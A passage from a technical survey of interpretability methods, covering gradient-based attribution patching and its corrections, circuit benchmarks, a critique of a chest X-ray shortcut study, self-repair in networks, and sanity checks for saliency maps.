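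The warning about agreement between methods still holds despite this objection. SHAP, IG and gradient × input explained the same probe and used the same background sentences, so they could have agreed even if GPT-2 used none of the features. This experiment shows why it is a mistake to train a probe, explain it with SHAP and then describe the result as what the language model relies on.

### Added and deleted sentiment

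Because nobody knows in advance which features should matter in a natural sentence, Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. In some they deleted the only sentiment word, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for added sentiment and 0.52 for deleted sentiment, where 0.5 is chance.

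The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since the gap between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They also infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

Position could also explain the difference. The added clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features, but a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The averaged scores, which contain no information about the particular sentence, also reached 0.79 on additions, which suggests the added clauses tended to change the same features each time. Running the addition pairs in reverse, so that the edit deletes the final clause, would help separate the two explanations.

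### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching avoids the mismatch of targets because it estimates the effect of an intervention on the language model itself. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$, and let $a+\delta$ be the value of that activation in a run on another prompt. Activation patching measures $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, which takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching replaces the curve with its tangent at $a$:

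$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

One run on each prompt gives $\delta$ for every part, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. This saves a lot of computation because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its parts.

The smoke alarm from the first section illustrates how the tangent can mislead. Its hidden unit is $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z=1-x_1-x_2$, and its output is $1-h$. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ raises $z$ from −1 to 1 and $h$ from 0 to 1. Patching either of them lowers the output by 1. The estimates differ:

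| Patched value | Change | Gradient at the start | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, from (1,1) to (0,0) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $z$, from (1,1) to (0,0) | +2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $z$, from (0,0) to (1,1) | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

In the second row, the ReLU is flat at the starting point, so the estimate misses the whole effect. In the third row, the function is steep at the start but levels off halfway, so the estimate is twice the true effect.

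Trained models behave similarly. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35% for MLP neurons when they patched them before the nonlinear function and 4% when they patched them after it.

### Borrowing the path from integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the tangent estimate to connections. Its score for the connection from part $u$ to part $v$ is

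$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (the output measure with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially gradient × input, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. It therefore has the flat-gradient problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to develop integrated gradients.

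Hanna and colleagues adopted the same remedy. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' input vectors and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the input vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The researchers used $m=5$. In the alarm, five blends give gradients of −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0 with respect to the hidden unit's input. Multiplying their average of −0.4 by the change of 2 gives −0.8, which is close to the true effect of −1. The simple gradient missed this effect entirely.

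EAP-IG can also use measures that EAP cannot, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far a patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would score every connection at zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They kept the highest-scoring connections, replaced all others with their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the original behaviour that remained.

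- In subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had given too low a score to the essential connection from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG and exact patching both ranked it high.
- In naming the country for a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size.
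- In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt introduces Mary and John, then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the measure was the difference between the two names' logits.

EAP-IG was better than EAP at ranking the 50 or so most important connections, but it did not consistently estimate individual effects more accurately. A circuit can fail if it lacks just one of those top connections, so EAP's circuits could share most of their parts with circuits that people had found by hand and still not reproduce the behaviour.

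*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a different input attribution method that treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants on the backward pass. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, this raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching already worked better.

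### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang kept the gradient and added the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the gradient changes. Building $H$ for a large model would be impractical, but the correction only needs the product $H\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass to compute.

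The extra term can make the estimate worse when $\delta$ is large. Take $M(a)=a+a^2-a^3$, starting at $a=0$ with $\delta=1$. The true change is 1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the first-order estimate happens to be exact. The second derivative is 2, so the corrected estimate is $1+1=2$. Splitting the change into smaller steps and recomputing both derivatives at each step reduces the error. Two steps give an estimate of 1.25, and five give 1.04. In general, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

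Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
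| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The third row shows overshooting, as in the cubic example. In the last two rows, the error stays above 40% even with five steps.

Some of these remaining errors may come from something other than curvature, possibly from how the researchers computed the estimates or the reference effects. If IG varies a single head and holds everything else fixed, its score must approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

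One head in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names in the IOI task, has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th out of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the first-order estimate to flag unreliable estimates. For this head the ratio is $(0.404-0.174)/0.174=1.32$. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Since the ratio requires the same second-order term as the correction, it may be most useful for choosing which parts to patch exactly.

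The one-step correction can still miss some effects. In the alarm at $(1,1)$, the output is flat around $z=-1$, so both derivatives are zero and the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang treat an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, which would catch this case. Five steps give −0.8 because the later steps start beyond the bend.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched part rather than to the part's own nonlinearity. For attention heads this must be right, since a head's output passes only through linear steps before it joins the residual stream. For MLP neurons, however, their own figures suggest that the nonlinearity is responsible. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinear function $f$ is the same intervention with the same true effect, so the rise in error from 4% to 35% must come from $f$. They tried a local correction, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$,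 and the error exceeded 750%. But as written, this formula ignores how strongly the neuron's output affects the model's output, so its scale is wrong.

### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods by the circuits they produce. It covers 12 combinations of task and model, with tasks drawn from IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's parts. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, replaces the rest with their values from a corrupted prompt, and measures faithfulness at each size. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

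Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, ran a wide range of methods on it. These are average CPR scores on the validation data, with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts:

| Ranking method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 |
| Exact patching, one clean part into the corrupted run | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one corrupted part into the clean run | 1.15 |
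| IG with 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Gradient × input is the same method as attribution patching, and its low score is consistent with the failures described above. More surprisingly, IG scored higher than the exact interventions that gradient methods are supposed to approximate. RelP also scored lower than IG, even though it closely matches exact patching on IOI.

The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit at once, while exact patching here changes one part at a time, so the two measure different things. Patching one corrupted part into the clean run would rank redundant parts such as the alarm's two detectors last, even though a circuit needs at least one of them. Patching one clean part into the corrupted run misses parts that only work together, which is probably why that direction did hardly better than a random order. IG moves all the parts at once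 along its path, so its scores include some of their joint effects. Exact patching is a good reference for the effect of one part, but these single-part effects do not always show which parts belong in a circuit.

Matryoshka attribution trains its scores directly on the joint problem. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random number $k$ of parts to keep.
2. Turn the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher scores getting higher weights.
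3. Run the model with each part's activation blended according to its weight, between its own value and its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the output stays closer to the clean answer.

The method combines the two families, since every step intervenes on many parts and uses a gradient to learn from the result. Arora and colleagues prove that, under the simplest form of gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is a version of IG. A variant without training averaged 1.33, close to IG's 1.30, so most of the improvement comes from training. As of September 2026, the method led the benchmark's public leaderboard for circuits of connections with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry.

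Arora and colleagues describe two weaknesses of CPR. First, faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits the parts working against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit gets a higher score, so a score of 2.06 doesn't mean that the circuit is twice as accurate a description of the model. Matryoshka attribution also has an advantage on CPR because it trains on the same difference in logits that CPR measures. Second, large circuits account for most of the area under the faithfulness curve. A random order scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the parts to all of them.

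To reward small circuits, Arora and colleagues defined a second score, compactness, which counts how often the circuit still favors the right answer and gives equal weight to equal ratios of circuit size. Matryoshka attribution did better than IG on compactness for some kinds of parts and slightly worse for others. Training it more often on small circuits made it do better than IG but worsened its CPR somewhat.

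Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction also did well on the benchmark, where they tested circuits of connections in six combinations of task and model. In five, it beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and on a second measure that penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, the CPR scores were 1.19 for EAP, 1.83 for EAP-IG and 2.24 for the correction. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on IOI, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the correction 2.15.

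### Errors that circuits inherit from attribution

Much of mechanism discovery now depends on these estimates. Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool in automated circuit discovery, in work on circuits of SAE features and in large-scale circuit tracing. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that a leading method for SAE feature circuits used IG for its estimates. ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, patches connections exactly, which gives its circuits a firmer basis. How far a reader can trust a published circuit therefore depends partly on how its parts were chosen.

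A circuit built from EAP-IG scores is not independent evidence for an IG explanation of the same output, because both can average gradients over the same blends of the same two prompts, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If the pair of prompts is poorly chosen, or if five blends miss a sharp bend in the function, both results can be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would mean little.

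Researchers commonly use the estimates to draw up a short list and then patch the parts on it. This removes overrated parts but can't recover underrated ones that were left off the list, because nobody patches those. With a short list of 20 heads in GPT-2 Small, the head that detects repeated names would be among the 124 left out, and patching another 20 at random would have only a 16% chance of including it. Since the model has only 144 heads, the simplest solution is to patch them all.

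For larger models, researchers can replace all the low-scoring parts together and check whether the behaviour persists. If the circuit omits an important part, its faithfulness should drop. Redundancy can still hide the omission, as in the alarm example, where a circuit with one detector reproduces the output at $(1,1)$. Adding a third prompt on which only the omitted detector has fired would reveal the gap, so the choice of test prompts matters as much as the choice between a gradient and an exact patch.

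## Hospital labels on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital code or a letter marking the patient's left or right side. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model could learn to diagnose from that hospital's code instead of from the lungs, and would then fail at a hospital that labels its images differently. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for this shortcut inside a model. They found an attention head that attends to corner text, but removing the head made little difference to the diagnoses. They conclude that the head belongs to a circuit that tests of a model's output cannot detect. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the head has little to do with the diagnosis.

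### A head that attends to the corner

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined ViT-Base/16, which uses 196 patches and an extra class token that gathers information from the patches for the prediction. The model has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. They ran it on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and measured how each head divided the class token's attention among the patches.

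On the first X-ray they examined, one head, L8H10, gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch of corner text, while no other head gave more than 12.4% to any one patch. They then counted an image as affected if L8H10's average attention to nine corner patches was more than twice its average attention to 36 patches in the centre. By this measure, 123 images (62%) were affected. In those images the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, so the first X-ray was an extreme case.

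Muhumuza and Kalenzi checked whether the text was responsible by painting over the corner with texture from the surrounding tissue. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in the affected images and stayed about the same (0.99-fold) in the others. This is good evidence that something in the corner attracts the head's attention. It is less clear that the head responds to text specifically, because affected images had higher contrast in the corner, and the head's attention to the corner increased when the text was covered with a plain grey square instead. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call the head, L8H10, a corner-contrast detector. They don't report testing whether it responds differently to the codes of two hospitals.

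### From attention to diagnosis

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as occurring when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Corner text is a shortcut here only if it affects the head's attention and that attention affects the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted out the text and measured the effect on attention but not on the diagnosis, so they tested only the first condition.

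A patch that gets high attention can still contribute little, because its contribution also depends on the vector that the head computes from it, as with the head-based scores for film reviews. If a corner patch gets 0.35 of the attention and its vector would add 0.1 to the score for a disease at full attention, it contributes 0.035. A lung patch with an attention of 0.05 and a vector that would add 2 contributes 0.1, almost three times as much. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier study of text-reading heads, which measured where the heads attended but did not verify what the attended tokens encoded.

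Muhumuza and Kalenzi found L8H10 in a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, before it had learned any diagnoses. The head's attention to corners therefore can't have come from a correlation between hospital codes and disease, though later training on X-rays could have led the model to use the head to exploit that correlation. When they trained all layers of the model further on the 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. They suggest that this training reinforced the shortcut, but the total number of affected images rose by only two, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. A head with no influence on the diagnosis would also be likely to keep attending to corners, because changing it would do little to improve the model's diagnoses.

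### What the ablations measured

To test the second link, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set the head's output to zero in two chest X-ray classifiers that other people had trained. One chooses between four conditions and "no finding", and the other detects pneumonia. In the first classifier, they also zeroed L8H10 together with two other heads, L7H2 and L9H3. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

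| Ablation | Diagnoses changed, affected images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10, five-class model | 6 of 123 (4.9%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.340 |
| L8H10, pneumonia model | 1 of 123 (0.8%) | 0 of 77 | 0.435 |
| Three heads, five-class model | 12 of 123 (9.8%) | 9 of 77 (11.7%) | 0.532 |

If a classifier used L8H10 to read the text, removing the head should have changed the diagnosis for the affected images more often. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other heads must carry the same information, because the painting experiment verified the signal, which they take to rule out a weak one. But that experiment verified only an effect on attention, so the signal could still be too weak to affect the diagnosis.

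The table is also weak evidence that the head has no effect. With six changes in one group and four in the other, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction. In the pneumonia model, only one diagnosis changed. Counting changed labels is also a coarse measure, since a head could lower the probability of pneumonia from 95% to 70% without changing the label.

The choice of models and heads also makes zeroing L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 a poor test of whether several heads jointly read the labels. Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't report where L8H10 attends in the two classifiers. They chose L7H2 and L9H3 because their attention was narrow, but neither gave more than about 9% of it to any one patch, and there is no evidence that either attends to text. The five-class model was trained on a different collection of X-rays, in which the label text may not have been associated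 with any disease.

They also report no comparison with random heads from the same layers, though Alam's results on bias heads showed that this comparison is necessary. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that vision transformers stay accurate even with 30–50% of their heads disabled at random, so removing one head normally has little effect.

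### Self-repair

Redundancy remains a real possibility, and in language models it can be active, as with the backup heads in the first section. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's score with its total effect, which includes the reactions of later layers. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since damage should spread through the network, but it was often smaller.

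In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, such changes together restored most of the lost score. They named this the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair.

They use a small formula to explain why an ablation with no effect is ambiguous:

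$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Applied to the X-rays, $u$ is 1 if the image has corner text and 0 if it doesn't. The head adds $x=u$ to the score for a disease, later parts add $f$, and $y$ is the text's total contribution. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 as long as the head works normally and becomes $u$ if someone changes $x$. In erasure, $f=-x$, so the later parts always cancel the head. A third possibility is that nothing reads the head's output, so $y$ is always 0. These are the results for an image with text:

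| Test | Self-repair | Erasure | Nothing reads the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $x$ to 0, let later parts react | No change | No change | No change |
| Set $x$ to 0, hold later parts at their normal values | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | No change |
| Set $x$ and the later parts to 0 | Falls by 1 | No change | No change |
| Remove the text from the image | Falls by 1 | No change | No change |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi ran the first test, which can't tell the three cases apart. The second, path patching (described in the section on film reviews), identifies a head whose output no later part uses. The third, joint ablation, distinguishes self-repair from erasure, but only if the experimenter removes the right later parts. The last test also distinguishes them, and it requires no knowledge of the network.

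The right heads to ablate can be hard to find in advance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when three heads that copy names are removed from GPT-2 Small, two heads that normally suppress names account for 39% of the repair, but some other heads begin to contribute only after the ablation. A search for unusual attention in the intact model could miss these backups. For the X-ray classifier, it would be better to ablate L8H10, look for later heads whose direct effects grow, and then ablate those as well. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a run on the painted-over image would be better than setting them to zero.

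Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn more specifically against setting a head to zero. They measured repair for single heads as the change in the right word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. The rescaling step before the output may have produced 30% of the repair, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. Setting a head to zero distorts this step the most, so they recommend avoiding it, or else holding the scale fixed or using path patching.

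Repair also varied widely from word to word. It sometimes more than made up for the loss, but on average it was incomplete, so removing an important head should usually have some effect that can be detected with a finer measure than whether labels change.

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and it is unclear whether an X-ray classifier repairs itself in the same way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven language model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution, even in ordinary runs. They also cite work on vision transformers in which the layers' contributions tend to reinforce each other.

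### Editing the image

Painting out the text removes it before it reaches any head, so no backup head can supply it. If the text affects the diagnosis, the diagnosis should therefore change, even if the effect runs through ten heads instead of one. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the painted-over images and could have run the classifiers on them to compare the diagnoses, but they don't report doing so. A change in the diagnosis would have shown that the classifier relies on the text, and the ablations would then have suggested that the information takes other routes. If the diagnosis had stayed the same, that would have suggested that the head is harmless. Even then, the classifier might rely on other traces of the hospital, such as the image borders, so it would also help to add a label to images that lack one.

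DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had run a test of this kind six years earlier in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained a convolutional network in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive images came from the collection that Muhumuza and Kalenzi later used, and the negative images came from a single US hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label. On X-rays from other hospitals, the network lost half its predictive performance.

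DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters marking left and right. The researchers then trained another network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network altered the lungs and often added or removed the letters.

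Neither result proved that the classifier used the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (a fall of 5.63 in log odds) and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one (a rise of 13.85). As a control, they made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more.

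These figures come from one pair of images, so they can't show how often the letters determine a diagnosis. They also come from a different network, so they aren't direct evidence about L8H10. But they count against Muhumuza and Kalenzi's claim that mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot. The claim holds for one kind of behavioural test, measuring accuracy on more images from the same hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that even testing accuracy at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there, such as one based on the patient's sex. Swapping a marker avoids this weakness because it changes only the suspected cue.

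### Text-reading heads that do affect the output

Researchers have tested both links in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Text in an image can mislead CLIP. For example, it may label a cat as a goose if someone has written "Goose" across the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention went to patches with text. They then tried removing heads in that order, and restored any head whose removal didn't make the model more accurate on images with misleading text. A head that attends to text without contributing to the errors therefore stays in the model.

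Removing 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest version of CLIP tested raised accuracy on images with misleading text from 46.9% to 66.8% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. Blurring the text instead raised accuracy to 68.5%, so removing the heads achieved about 92% of the gain from blurring. In one of the larger versions, it achieved only 67%, which suggests that more of the text's influence there bypasses the removed heads. The X-ray study does not compare an edit to the image with an edit to the network in this way.

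Hufe and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP adapted for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the text heads raised it back to 81.4%. Liu and colleagues got gains of up to 46.9% on CLIP models by shifting the attention of selected heads away from the image patches. Redundancy therefore doesn't always prevent tests of the output from detecting text-reading heads. However, CLIP learned from captions, so reading text was more useful in its training than in training on ImageNet labels.

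### Saliency maps that disagree

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to decide what to edit, so another method might have led them to different edits. Grad-CAM, a popular method for medical images, produces coarse maps because it weights the activations of one late layer by the gradient of the diagnosis score, then enlarges the result to the size of the image. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps highlighted similar areas, but also wires, tubes and annotations.

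Even methods closely related to Grad-CAM can disagree. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows five such methods producing substantially different results for the same model and the same X-ray of an enlarged heart. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, Grad-CAM and a variant called Score-CAM disagreed over large, connected regions of a blood cell, while integrated gradients and SHAP differed in scattered pixels. Disagreement over large regions is more likely to mislead a doctor, because each map looks like a coherent explanation of the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, which rules out directly comparing Grad-CAM's regions with SHAP's pixels.

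Tests that remove the highlighted pixels don't always show which attribution method is better. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compares Grad-CAM with a method that combines attention weights and gradients across layers. It concludes that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but its results are mixed. Barekatain and Glocker deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve (lower is better). For blood cells, Grad-CAM scored 0.27 against the other method's 0.36 on one vision transformer, but 0.60 against 0.42 on another.

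Some researchers judge saliency maps against radiologists instead. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. That is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it doesn't establish that they misrepresent the model. If a classifier relies on a hospital code, a faithful map will highlight the code and be scored as wrong when compared with a radiologist's reading.

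## Saliency maps that look the same after the model is randomised

A saliency map can look convincing without containing any information about what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp pictures, to map one X-ray for a network that estimates children's bone age. They then replaced every weight in the network with a random number, which erased all it had learned, and made a second map of the same X-ray. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Such a map reflects the X-ray itself, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on a hospital label in the image.

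### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this comparison into two sanity checks. The first randomises the weights in stages:

1. Compute a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained layer is left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

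In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

In the second check, the experimenters shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

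For the first check, they randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, both trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used these smaller networks for the second check too.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps from the trained and randomised models in four ways. Two were rank correlations between pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the maps. As a reference point, the average SSIM between gradient maps and pure noise was 0.0003.

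| Method | How it makes a map | After the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of a late layer, weighted by gradients | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients (IG), gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's distance from the baseline | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative values that reach a ReLU | Map barely changes |
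| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Map barely changes |

Training the model on shuffled labels gave similar results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The guided backpropagation maps also changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Whether IG passes the randomisation test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of its scores. In an MNIST image the background is black, and so is the usual baseline, so a background pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are. Random weights give the digit's own pixels random positive and negative scores, but a map that shows only the size of the scores still looks like a digit. The correlation of absolute values therefore stayed high in the experiments, while the signed correlation on Inception v3 fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

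### Maps that redraw the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer can easily take the outline of a bird for the reason the network answered "bird".

Convolution produces part of this effect. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to units that are on. In a uniform region, the nearby units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes and the map shows the edge even if the filter is random.

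Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this for a random network with one convolutional layer. With enough filters, the guided map approximates the input whichever class is being explained, while the plain gradient gives noise.

A tiny case illustrates why. Take a patch of two pixels, $(1,0)$, and four filters that all respond to it: $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Let their weights in the output be 1, 1, −2 and −2. The plain gradient is

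$$(1,1)+(1,-1)-2(1,2)-2(1,-2)=(-2,0)$$

Guided backpropagation drops the two filters with negative weights and returns $(2,0)$, which is the patch at twice the brightness. Reversing the sign of all four weights makes the network compute the opposite output, and the plain gradient reverses too. But guided backpropagation then keeps the other two filters and returns $(4,0)$, which is the same picture after rescaling.

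Filters that respond to a patch resemble it slightly on average. Adding them with positive weights strengthens the resemblance and averages out the rest. For 3 × 3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to copy the patch closely. Their theorem doesn't directly cover trained weights, but they found that in a trained VGG-16, another convolutional network, the guided map for a photograph of a tabby cat barely changed between randomly chosen classes.

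Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have a related fault, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) analysed in *When Explanations Lie*. These versions pass only positive relevance backwards, so each layer redistributes it in non-negative shares. Suppose each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts with class A, the split goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.4)$, $(0.52,0.48)$ and $(0.504,0.496)$. If it starts with class B, the split after three layers is $(0.496,0.504)$, so the map barely depends on which class is being explained.

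On VGG-16, such a rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the eight families of modified backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLift produced maps that depended on the later layers. DeepLift lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. It also failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, which is good evidence for their account of why the other rules fail.

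### Objections to the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain the failures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond most to the digit, in which case a correct map for it would look the same. ImageNet photographs can have a similar problem because they often show one object in the centre.

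They therefore designed tasks for which the right map should differ from a random network's:

- In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- In another, a rectangle or circle could appear beside a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
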